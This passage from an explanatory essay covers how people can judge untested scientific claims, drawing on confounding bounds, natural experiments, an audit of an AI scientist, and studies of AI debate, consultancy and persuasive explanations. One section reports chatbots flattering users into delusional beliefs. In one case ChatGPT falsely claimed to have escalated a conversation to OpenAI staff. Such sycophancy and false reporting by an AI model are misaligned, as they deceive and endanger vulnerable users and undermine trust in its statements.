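Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* (2009; first published in 1959) that smokers' extra risk was too large for this kind of explanation. Jerome Cornfield's argument limits how much a confounder can explain, without anyone having to measure the confounder.

Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a hidden trait multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *r*. A share *p*₁ of smokers and a smaller share *p*₀ of non-smokers have the trait. If people without the trait have a risk of *b*, the average risk is *b*[1 + *p*₁(*r* − 1)] among smokers and *b*[1 + *p*₀(*r* − 1)] among non-smokers. The ratio between the two groups is

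*R* = [1 + *p*₁(*r* − 1)] / [1 + *p*₀(*r* − 1)]

As *r* grows, the two 1s at the front matter less, and *R* rises toward *p*₁/*p*₀ but never passes it. Cigarette smokers had roughly nine times the risk of non-smokers. A trait that explained all of that difference would therefore have to be at least nine times as common among smokers.

If 5 percent of non-smokers had the trait, more than 45 percent of smokers would need to have it. Even if 60 percent of smokers had it, the trait would have to multiply the risk by about 54. If more than one in nine non-smokers had the trait, it could not explain the difference, because more than 100 percent of smokers would need to have it. Burney's heavy smokers had about 24 times the risk of non-smokers, so the trait would have to be at least 24 times as common among them as among non-smokers.

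A trait that is *q* times as common among smokers can produce a ratio of at most

*R* = *qr* / (*q* + *r* − 1)

which happens when every smoker has it. If *q* and *r* are equal, both must be at least 17.5 to give a ratio of nine. Nobody knew of an inherited trait with anything like such strong links to smoking and to lung cancer.

The bound is much less useful for weak correlations. If one group has 1.2 times the risk of another, a confounder with *q* and *r* of only about 1.7 could explain the whole difference, and income, diet or exercise could plausibly be that strong. Many reported correlations between foods and diseases are about this weak. The bound also holds only if the data are sound, so it doesn't protect against a biased sample.

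### What genetic studies found

Scientists rejected Fisher's hypothesis long before they could examine the genes. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* explains that they relied mainly on changes over time. After smoking spread, lung cancer became much more common within a few decades, which is faster than a population's genes can change. Smoking also accounted for most of the gap between the sexes. In Britain in 1953, men died of lung cancer about five times as often as women, but only 1.4 times as often after adjusting for how much each sex had smoked. In 1996, researchers reported that in pairs of identical twins where only one smoked, the smokers had more lung cancer despite having the same genes as their twins.

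Fisher turned out to be right that such genes exist. The 15q25 region of chromosome 15 contains genes for the receptors that nicotine attaches to. *Chromosome 15q25 (CHRNA3-CHRNA5) Variation Impacts Indirectly on Lung Cancer Risk* (Wang, Broderick and colleagues, 2011) compared 4,343 lung cancer patients with 1,479 other people. Two variants in this region raised the odds of lung cancer by factors of 1.44 and 1.35, and each copy of a variant was associated with smoking about one extra cigarette a day. *Bridging the clinical gaps* cites an analysis of 38,617 smokers in which the best-known variant in the region had an odds ratio of 1.33 for smoking behavior.

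These links are far too weak for Fisher's hypothesis to explain the correlation. As a rough calculation, putting 1.33 and 1.44 into the last formula gives a ratio of about 1.08. A confounder of that strength could make harmless smoking appear to raise the risk of lung cancer by about 8 percent, but smokers' risk was about 800 percent higher. If genes explained the whole correlation, smoking should make no difference among people with the same variants. *A Flexible Bayesian Model for Studying Gene–Environment Interaction*, which uses data from Italy, found that smoking appears to raise the risk most in people whose genes put them at higher risk.

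Researchers disagree about how the variants increase the risk. Wang and colleagues concluded that the variants make people smoke more. In *Role of Nicotine Dependence*, which covers one type of lung cancer, dependence on nicotine accounted for only about 15 percent of the link. One extra cigarette a day does seem too little to explain the increase. Burney's figures imply roughly 5 more deaths per 100,000 for each daily cigarette, which would raise a moderate smoker's risk by about 6 percent, not 44. But people with the variants may also draw more smoke from each cigarette, and a count of cigarettes would miss that. According to *Causation, mediation and explanation*, errors of this kind make the indirect effect, here the part through smoking, look smaller than it is.

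### Other ways to study an unmeasured cause

In a natural experiment, something other than the researcher assigns the cause almost at random. In 1854 two companies supplied water to the same London streets. One took its water from a stretch of the Thames full of sewage, and the other had moved its intake upstream. John Snow counted 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses for the first company and 37 for the second. He concluded that something in the sewage caused the disease, about thirty years before scientists generally accepted that a bacterium causes cholera. His conclusion depended on the two companies' customers being otherwise similar, as neighbors on the same street usually were.

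Genes can also act as a natural experiment, because a child inherits one of each parent's two variants at random. People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, and companies spent heavily on drugs to raise it. In 2012 researchers studied people with a variant that raises HDL. If HDL protected the heart, the variant should have lowered their risk of a heart attack by about 13 percent, but it made almost no difference. This method assumes that the variant affects the disease only through the suspected cause. Researchers using the 15q25 variants to study smoking could not assume this unless they had ruled out that the variants also cause cancer in some other way.

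A negative control is a comparison in which the supposed cause can't have any effect. Older people who get a flu vaccine die less often in the flu season than those who don't. In one American study, their risk of death was 44 percent lower. But their risk was 61 percent lower before the season began, when there was no flu for the vaccine to prevent. At least part of the difference must have come from healthier people being more likely to get vaccinated.

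Researchers also check whether a larger dose goes with a larger effect, as it did among the doctors who smoked. This pattern is good evidence of a cause only if no confounder increases along with the dose.

| Method | Key assumption | Can cosmologists use it for the early universe? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural experiment | Whatever assigned the cause has no other link to the effect | No, because they have only one universe |
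| Genetic variant | The variant affects the outcome only through the supposed cause | No |
| Negative control | The confounder affects the control comparison too | Sometimes |
| Dose-response | No confounder rises with the dose | Not for an event that affected the whole universe |

Cosmologists can treat different parts of the sky as separate samples for some purposes. But if inflation happened, it happened to everything they can see, so they cannot compare places with and without it.

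When nobody can measure a proposed cause, people can still look for other causes of the same signal. In March 2014, a team using the BICEP2 telescope at the South Pole announced a swirling pattern in the faint radiation left over from the big bang, which gravitational waves from inflation would produce. Dust in our own galaxy produces a similar pattern, and BICEP2 had observed at only one frequency. The Planck satellite had also observed at a higher frequency, where dust shines much more brightly. When the two teams combined their data, they found that dust could account for most of the signal and that the evidence for gravitational waves was no longer significant. They could make this check because the dust was measurable, but rival causes often aren't.

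### An audit of an AI scientist

KOSMOS is an AI system that reads papers, analyzes data and proposes hypotheses. In *When AI Does Science* (November 2025), Nusrat and Nusrat independently checked three of its hypotheses about how cells and tumors respond to radiation. They tested how often randomly chosen genes would give a result as strong as the one KOSMOS had pointed to. This null simulation shows what to expect if the genes in a hypothesis are nothing special.

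The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that helps stop damaged cells from dividing. The second was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, before irradiation predicts how strongly certain groups of other genes will respond in breast cancer cells. The third was that a score based on 12 genes predicts how soon prostate cancer returns after treatment.

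| Hypothesis | Data | Result | Random genes that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair genes and p53 | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% | False |
| OGT | 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
| CDO1 | 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% | Well supported |
| 12-gene score | 248 patients | Put 61.3% of comparable pairs of patients in the right order | 1.7% | Uncertain |

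The first verdict is too strong. With only four cell lines, two rankings will be identical or exactly reversed one time in twelve by chance, so these data could hardly have settled the question. Still, they gave KOSMOS no reason to propose the link, and the correlation was in the wrong direction.

The verdict on CDO1 may be too generous. Out of 10,000 random genes, 39 had a correlation at least as strong. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so around 80 of them would probably correlate as strongly. If KOSMOS picked CDO1 after searching all 20,000, it was bound to find such a gene. The result means much more if KOSMOS picked it mainly from earlier research. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same data as KOSMOS, and a test on new cell lines would help to show whether the correlation is more than chance.

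KOSMOS also proposed both genes as "upstream regulators", meaning causes of the response to radiation, but the audit tested only whether they predict it. The group of genes associated with CDO1 is especially active in the basal-like subtype of breast cancer, so the subtype might be a confounder that affects both CDO1 and the response. A laboratory could test whether CDO1 itself affects the response by switching it off in some cells before irradiating them.

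The 12-gene score ordered patients better than most random scores did, but 37 percent of random scores separated high-risk from low-risk patients by at least as much. Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that the score mostly reflects how fast the tumor's cells are dividing, which many sets of genes would pick up.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Accurate prediction may not reveal the cause, even with error-free data. In *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, Yuan and Liu (2026) imagine an object moving in a circle around a fixed center. Under one law, the pull toward the center weakens with the square of the distance, as gravity does. Under another, it grows in proportion to the distance, as a spring's pull does. If the two pulls are equally strong at the circle's radius, both laws give exactly the same motion forever.

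Someone could tell the two laws apart by holding the object still at twice that radius and letting go, but not by taking more readings of the circular orbit, however many. At twice the radius, the spring-like pull is eight times as strong as the gravity-like one, so the object falls inward faster under the spring-like law. In Yuan and Liu's example, an observer with one noisy reading shortly after release would still pick the wrong law about 25 percent of the time. After ten releases, the error rate falls to about 1.5 percent.

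This helps to explain why the planetary model that Mullainathan's team trained predicted orbits well but implied wrong laws of gravity. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team found the problem. They trained the model on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions for new sequences had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further on examples of the true gravitational force, had it predict the force in other cases, and used another program to search for a formula that fitted those predictions.

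Newton's formula for gravity depends on the two masses and the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues tested five samples of planetary systems and got five different formulas, three of which left out distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law, so the test could detect the law when a model had learned it. Models that had learned the board game Othello gave similar results. They nearly always chose legal moves, but when the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often drew an incorrect board that allowed the same legal moves.

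Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, replied that the extra training had damaged what the model had learned. They repeated the experiment without changing the model, using a linear fit to read the force from its internal activity. These readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 after extra training. The formula they extracted contained Newton's inverse-square term along with some leftover terms. They also found the opposite error on a simulated supernova, where extra training made a model that had learned very little look competent.

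The reply from Internò and colleagues is a good reason not to conclude that the model had learned nothing about gravity. But they used the true forces to find the right pattern in the model's activity. Their result shows that the information was there, but not that the model used it to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues had raised this problem with such methods, since people may be able to read several quantities out of a model that uses only one of them.

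Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the model's design instead. The original model had divided space into 7,000 steps in each direction and did poorly at learning which steps were next to each other. Liu and colleagues gave their models exact coordinates. A model given the last 100 positions mainly represented the shape of the ellipse, as Johannes Kepler did, while one given only the last two represented the force almost perfectly, as in Newton's theory. Two positions are enough because they give the planet's location and velocity, which determine how it moves next.

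The researchers chose two positions and looked for a force because they already knew Newton's laws. Nobody could make those choices so confidently for an unknown law. It may work better to let an AI system run its own experiments. In one simulated world from *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had 16 rounds of experiments and then wrote down a law in which the pull is inversely proportional to distance rather than to its square. People can test a written law in new situations without interpreting the model's internal activity.

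### When accurate prediction is enough

For many purposes people do not need the right mechanism. Sailors used tide tables long before anyone could explain the tides, and biologists use AlphaFold's protein shapes without a theory of folding. If the 12-gene score holds up in new patients, doctors could use it to decide which patients to check more often, whatever the genes do. Liu and colleagues found that the model that fitted ellipses predicted orbits better than the one that learned the force, because it was less sensitive to small errors. Fisher himself thought it rational for a smoker to quit as insurance, without waiting for proof that smoking was the cause.

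Prediction is not enough when people want to change the outcome. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The models predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. This matched the data because hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed care.

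A model can also fail when it has to predict much further ahead than it did in training. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that were trained to predict the next moment in simulated videos of a pendulum and then run on their own for 400 steps, or 20 seconds. The typical error was about 50 degrees for the model that had to learn everything from the images and labels, and about 13 degrees for the model that had a built-in form for the laws of motion and learned the details.

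Accurate predictions at ordinary scales also cannot settle which theory of quantum gravity is right, because different theories can agree at those scales. Releasing the object at a different radius would distinguish the two laws that give the same circular orbit, but physicists do not yet have an equivalent test for theories of quantum gravity.

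## Whether people can tell a true explanation from a persuasive false one

In September 2011, physicists using the OPERA detector in Italy reported that neutrinos from CERN, about 730 kilometers away, arrived roughly 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would. This would violate relativity, but theorists quickly wrote dozens of papers on how neutrinos might do it. A few months later, the OPERA team found that a loose fiber-optic cable had thrown off its timing and made the neutrinos appear faster than light.

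In July 2023 a group in South Korea claimed that a material called LK-99 conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure, which no known material does. Junhui Cao and Alexey Kavokin suggested that a combination of two mechanisms might explain the claimed superconductivity. Other laboratories then made purer samples, which did not superconduct, and traced one of the most striking measurements to an impurity, copper sulfide.

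Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, points out that theorists can explain things that don't exist because they are free to change assumptions, relax constraints or modify the laws of physics. The faster-than-light neutrinos that OPERA reported are an example. When a star exploded in 1987, its neutrinos reached Earth about three hours before its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. But a theorist could still defend OPERA's result by supposing that the effect depends on energy, since the star's neutrinos had only about a thousandth of the energy of CERN's.

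It is useful to work out what would follow if a surprising report were true, and some theorists used the same methods to argue that OPERA's report was false. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that neutrinos moving at the reported speed should lose much of their energy on the way, which OPERA's had not done. But it would be a mistake to count a good explanation of an effect as evidence for it, because the explanation only accounts for why the effect would happen if it were real.

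Abram suggests testing AI systems by asking them to explain an invented phenomenon that is surprising but not impossible. The systems could not look up the answer, so a consistent explanation would be a sign of creativity. However, the better a system does on this test, the weaker its explanations are as evidence that an effect is real. If it can write a plausible explanation for 95 percent of real effects and 90 percent of invented ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so a plausible explanation raises the odds that an effect is real by only about 6 percent. Abram also warns that the test could reward explanations containing errors that only an expert would notice.

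### Arguments about things people already know

Most people would say that a bedroom is a good place to listen to talk radio in private. When researchers asked GPT-4o to argue against this, it wrote that people in many households share bedrooms. That argument adds no information about the person in the question, but it might still make a reader less sure of the answer.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on 100 questions from two tests of common sense. People rated a right or a wrong answer to each question from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Some also saw an argument by GPT-4o for the answer, against it, or both. The difference between the average ratings of right and wrong answers shows how well people told them apart.

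| What people saw with the answer | Difference, social situations | Difference, general common sense |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | 1.76 | 1.94 |
| Argument for it | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Argument against it | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Both arguments | 0.97 | 1.46 |

Every kind of argument narrowed the difference between the ratings of right and wrong answers. Arguments for wrong answers raised the ratings of those answers by almost half a point. Arguments for right answers lowered their ratings, perhaps because people wondered why anyone would need to argue for something so obvious. The ratings without arguments, however, came from an earlier study with different participants. Right answers were still rated higher on average, but these were questions on which ordinary people are the experts, whereas most readers have no knowledge of their own to rely on when the question is about quantum gravity.

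### Explanations that people cannot check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They recruited high school graduates and gave each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. An AI model, DeepSeek R1, had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

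The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generated while working on the problem, and the third saw a summary of that text. The fourth saw arguments for the answer that a different model wrote afterward, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it.

Since half of the answers were wrong, a group's overall accuracy is the average of how often it accepted right answers and how often it rejected wrong ones. The second of these is therefore

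wrong answers rejected = 2 × accuracy − right answers accepted

For the group that saw arguments for the answer, this gives 2 × 58.3 − 75.0 = 41.6 percent.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.9% | 46.7% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Arguments for it | 75.0% | 41.6% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
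| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 47.8% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 60.4% | 41.9% |

(The study also reports directly how often people accepted wrong answers, and those figures differ from the ones derived here by about one percentage point.)

Palod and colleagues found that arguments for an answer made people more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Only the group that saw arguments both for and against the answer rejected more than half of the wrong answers. They conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative".

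Arguments for the answer did carry some information, since they raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by only 5. The last column, which Palod and colleagues call false trust, is highest for the group that saw no explanation, so by this measure every kind of explanation helped a bit. They attribute the result to the participants' limited knowledge, but they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little.

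These differences are uncertain. Each group made about 200 judgments, and the gap of 6.6 points between the best and worst groups is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it.

Even if the figures are accurate, a person's acceptance was weak evidence that an answer was right. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted 67.7 percent of right answers and 46.9 percent of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. For people who saw only arguments for the answer, the ratio was about 1.3. If an AI system proposed many hypotheses, one in ten of them true, and people judged them as well as the group that saw both sides did, only about 14 percent of the hypotheses they accepted would be true.

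People were also poor judges of which explanations had helped them. They said that 83 percent of the arguments for an answer helped them understand how the AI had reached it, although those arguments came from another model that had no part in reaching it. They said this of only 57 percent of the reasoning traces. People accepted the answer 87 percent of the time when they found a trace helpful and 36 percent of the time when they found it unhelpful. But their judgments of the answer were right less often when they found the trace helpful, at 56 percent compared with 67 percent.

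For untested claims, the most relevant participants may be those who said they could not solve a problem. On those problems, people were right 47 percent of the time with the answer alone, 57 percent with arguments on both sides, and 59 percent with the reasoning trace. These groups are smaller still, so the two-point gap between the last two means little.

### When explanations do help

A second study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), had a much more encouraging result. The researchers gave 80 university students, in four groups of 20, ten logic questions from the American law school admission test. The students chose their own answers after seeing ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were correct.

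| What students saw with the AI's answer | Overall accuracy | Right answer despite an AI error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| The AI's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 35.0% |

The students who read the AI's explanations did better than the AI, which was right 60 percent of the time. They agreed with it more often when it was right and caught more of its mistakes. The groups were small, but a gain of 24 points is hard to attribute to chance. The students still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

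The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people look at a grid of shapes and choose the missing one. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times. They were right 37 percent of the time alone, 50 percent after seeing the AI's answer and 49 percent after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but it rose when they saw the explanation.

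Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a written argument better than a pattern of shapes. The models and the quality of their explanations also differed. Another likely reason is that a logic question contains everything a reader needs to answer it. If the explanation says a conclusion follows from the second sentence, the reader can look at that sentence. The entrance exam in Palod and colleagues' study, by contrast, required knowledge most participants did not have.

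If this is right, explanations, like other ways of checking reasoning, help people find a faulty step but not test an assumption. A clear explanation of why a region of space has finitely many states, for example, might only make the idea feel more natural.

### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a less expert judge decides. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped the honest side would usually win, because lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides. In the experiments below, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

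*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). For each topic they wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. One pair was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported early research.

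Each person picked a statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 made three short arguments each, and then chose again. People in the consultancy group questioned a single copy instead of reading a debate. About half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Consultancy made people more confident, but their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

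The improvement from debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The debate group started well below the 50 percent that guessing would give, so more than half of its gain only brought it up to that level. Its 92 people gave 38 correct answers at first and 53 at the end. With so few people, the margin of error on the final percentage runs from about 47 to 68 percent, which includes 50. The two groups also ended only 9 points apart, which could be due to chance. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no outside expert checked them.

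People were somewhat more likely to be right when they were more confident after reading the arguments. Judgments made with at least 85 percent confidence were correct 75 percent of the time, but they made up only 28 percent of all judgments.

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), was about COVID-19, on which many people already had strong opinions. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half skeptical of those views, assessed factual claims such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. The AI systems, copies of GPT-4o, could cite scientific sources, and the judges could ask them questions. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

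Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, and both groups of people improved by about 7 points. Consultancy barely changed accuracy, which went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. This small average change combines two large and opposite effects, which can be worked out from the study's detailed results.

| Session | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
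| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 63% | 70% |

A single AI adviser was very persuasive, whichever side it took. About half of the people who started with the right answer changed their minds after an adviser argued against it.

Whether one adviser is better than a debate therefore depends on how often the adviser is right. If it is right on a share *q* of questions, and people respond to it as they did here, their accuracy will be

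0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*)

This is higher than debate's 70 percent when *q* is above about 0.7. If the adviser is right 90 percent of the time, people will be right about 79 percent of the time, but they would be right 90 percent of the time if they accepted everything it said. Debate is most useful when nobody knows how often the AI is right, which is usually the case with untested claims.

### What the judge already believes

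Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor information that fits existing beliefs. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, argue that it threatens methods like debate. Ideally, a judge would start with no opinion and not know which side the AI system really favors. In practice, judges often know the system's answer, and they may assume that a system worth evaluating is usually right.

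To test this, the researchers gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions with help from an AI model that got exactly three of them right. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of the people first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

After talking to the model, people were right 71 percent of the time, compared with the 75 percent they would have reached by simply taking its answers. Reading both sides made no significant difference overall, but it made people less inclined to move toward the model's answer, and they were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. That may matter more than a small gain in average accuracy to someone worried mainly about accepting a false claim.

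In a second study, people became more confident in an AI's answers after searching online to check them, even when the answers were wrong.

Questioning the model sometimes worked better. Recchia and colleagues read 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the model's answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person had got the model to contradict itself, had pieced the answer together by asking in different ways, or both. People can use the same method on an untested claim because it only requires comparing the system's statements with each other, but it would not catch a system that is consistently wrong.

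Confirmation bias can also lead people to reject a true claim. A physicist who has seen a hundred worthless AI-generated papers will probably read the next one looking for its flaws. Debate organizers could reduce both problems by presenting a claim and its main rival without saying where either came from. That is no longer possible for Chandrasekaran's theory, because most physicists who might judge it already know about OpenAI's part in it.

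### Questions that have no known answer

Every experiment described here used questions with known answers, because the researchers could not otherwise have scored the judges. This matters a great deal for debate, because in two of the studies the debater on the right side could draw on support that its opponent lacked. Rahman and colleagues' debaters could quote published studies, and Carro and colleagues note that the facts behind their true statements were probably in the models' training data.

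Carro and colleagues also review earlier experiments that suggest this advantage is important. Debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without such a text, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

When a claim hasn't been tested, neither debater knows whether it is true. One can still show that the other's derivation contains a mistake, so debate may be a good way to examine an argument. It is less clear what would give the true side an advantage in a debate over whether space has finitely many states. If the evidence fits both sides equally well, the more persuasive debater may win.

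Researchers could find out more by holding debates about results not yet published, such as the protein shapes in the CASP contest or future observations from a new telescope. Neither debater could look up the answer, and the researchers could score the judges once the results were published.

### People who thought they had made a breakthrough

Outside the laboratory, some people have been badly harmed by accepting false explanations. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, spent almost 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical theory that could break encryption and make objects levitate. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (Hill and Freedman, 2025) reports that he kept asking whether the theory was real and that ChatGPT always reassured him. In effect, he was in a consultancy session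 where the consultant always argued for the same side.

Brooks had no earlier mental health problems, according to Pakistan Today's *Man spends 300 hours with ChatGPT, ends up with mental health issues* (2025). ChatGPT also told him, falsely, that it had passed the conversation to people at OpenAI for review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the case, said he too briefly believed this. Brooks recovered after he turned to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini. OpenAI said Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks is suing OpenAI.

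Tom Millar, a former prison officer in Ontario, had a similar experience with physics. In April 2025 he asked ChatGPT a question about the speed of light, and he says it replied that nobody had ever thought of things this way. Within weeks he had submitted dozens of papers to scientific journals. He also wrote a nearly 400-page book presenting a single theory of the universe. The Straits Times' *‘I applied to be pope’* (2026) reports that he was later hospitalized twice and lost his marriage and his savings. He began to doubt the theory after reading about another Canadian who had been through the same thing.

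These cases are extreme, and nobody knows how common they are, but they show that a person can repeatedly ask for criticism and never get any. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which tends to reward agreement. Long conversations make the problem worse. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behavior at Anthropic, said that a chatbot deep in a conversation can have trouble recognizing that its answers have become absurd and correcting itself, according to Longreads (2025).

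### Checks for people in this position

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a widely read post on the forum LessWrong, advises people who think they have made a scientific breakthrough with a chatbot's help. It lists some warning signs: the person has usually not published research in the field, the idea often combines several subjects and uses new terms, and the chatbot may praise the person as well as the idea, or say that the person's doubts show the idea is sound.

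The first check is to show a written summary to a leading model that has no memory of the earlier conversations. The person should decide beforehand how much weight to give its answer, and should not say whose work it is, because chatbots tend to criticize the user's own ideas too gently. If the new model criticizes the work, the person should not take the criticism back to the first chatbot, which will probably explain it away.

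Suppose one in a thousand such discoveries is real, and the new model approves 90 percent of the real ones and 10 percent of the false ones. Its approval then has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the probability that a discovery is real from 0.1 percent to about 0.9 percent. Approval from the original chatbot would barely change the probability, because the chatbot approves nearly everything.

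The second check is to state a specific numerical prediction, register it publicly, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong. The post describes this as even more important than the first check. If an experiment would cost too much, the post suggests shrinking the hypothesis until it is simple enough to test. However, shrinking an untested claim may remove the part that nobody can measure.

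The third check is to write the shortest, clearest version of the claim and ask experts to comment. They may not answer because they receive so many of these claims, as Millar found.

One reader of the post objected that good science does not always start with a testable prediction. A theory can be valuable because, for example, it explains the same observations more simply. The reader suggested asking instead whether the person making a claim knows the current state of the field, including the mathematics its main theories use. That check needs no new instrument and would probably screen out most of the claims the post describes. But Hsu would have passed it easily, and his paper on GPT-5's criterion still tested for the wrong property.

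## How much several weak checks add up to, and what to do meanwhile

No check that people can run today settles an untested claim, so they will usually have to combine several. How much this helps depends on how many of the claims being checked are false and on whether the checks miss the same false ones.

### One good check and a thousand hypotheses

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, 10 of which are true, and that a check passes 80 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones. The check has a likelihood ratio of 8, but only about 7 percent of the 107 hypotheses it passes are true, because it passes 8 of the 10 true ones and 99 of the 990 false ones.

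Suppose people run a second, equally good check on the 107 hypotheses that passed the first. If its errors are independent of the first check's errors, it leaves 6.4 true hypotheses and 9.9 false ones on average, so 39 percent of those left are true. A third independent check would raise this to 84 percent, but the three checks together would have rejected about half of the true hypotheses. If the second check instead makes exactly the same errors as the first, it passes all 107, and the share that are true stays at about 7 percent.

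Weaker checks add up slowly even when they are independent. A hypothesis that starts at 1 percent needs to pass seven checks with a likelihood ratio of 2 before it is more likely true than false. With a ratio of 1.2, it needs to pass 26.

### When checkers make the same mistakes

Real checkers fall somewhere between these extremes. The correlation *ρ* between two checkers' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. If each check passes a share *p* of some group of hypotheses, the share that passes both is

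*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how correlated AI judges' errors are when they choose the better of two answers to a prompt. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

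The table applies these correlations to the two checks in the example.

| Correlation between errors | True hypotheses that pass both | False hypotheses that pass both | Share of survivors that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 6.4 | 9.9 | 39% |
| 0.21 (small open models) | 6.7 | 28.6 | 19% |
| 0.56 (three leading models) | 7.3 | 59.8 | 11% |
| 1 (identical) | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Nobody has measured the correlation for untested scientific claims, and it could be higher or lower than 0.56. If it is close to that, a check by a second leading model adds little to a check by the first.

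More judges do not solve the problem. A standard formula converts *n* judges with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

This gives about 3.5 for the ten small judges. The result never exceeds 1/*ρ*, however large *n* gets, and 1/*ρ* is about 1.8 when *ρ* is 0.56.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar loss on a simpler task. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while independent judges would be expected to be right 99.99 percent of the time. Kohli estimates that only about 7 to 14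 percent of the panel's shortfall arises because some questions are hard for every model.

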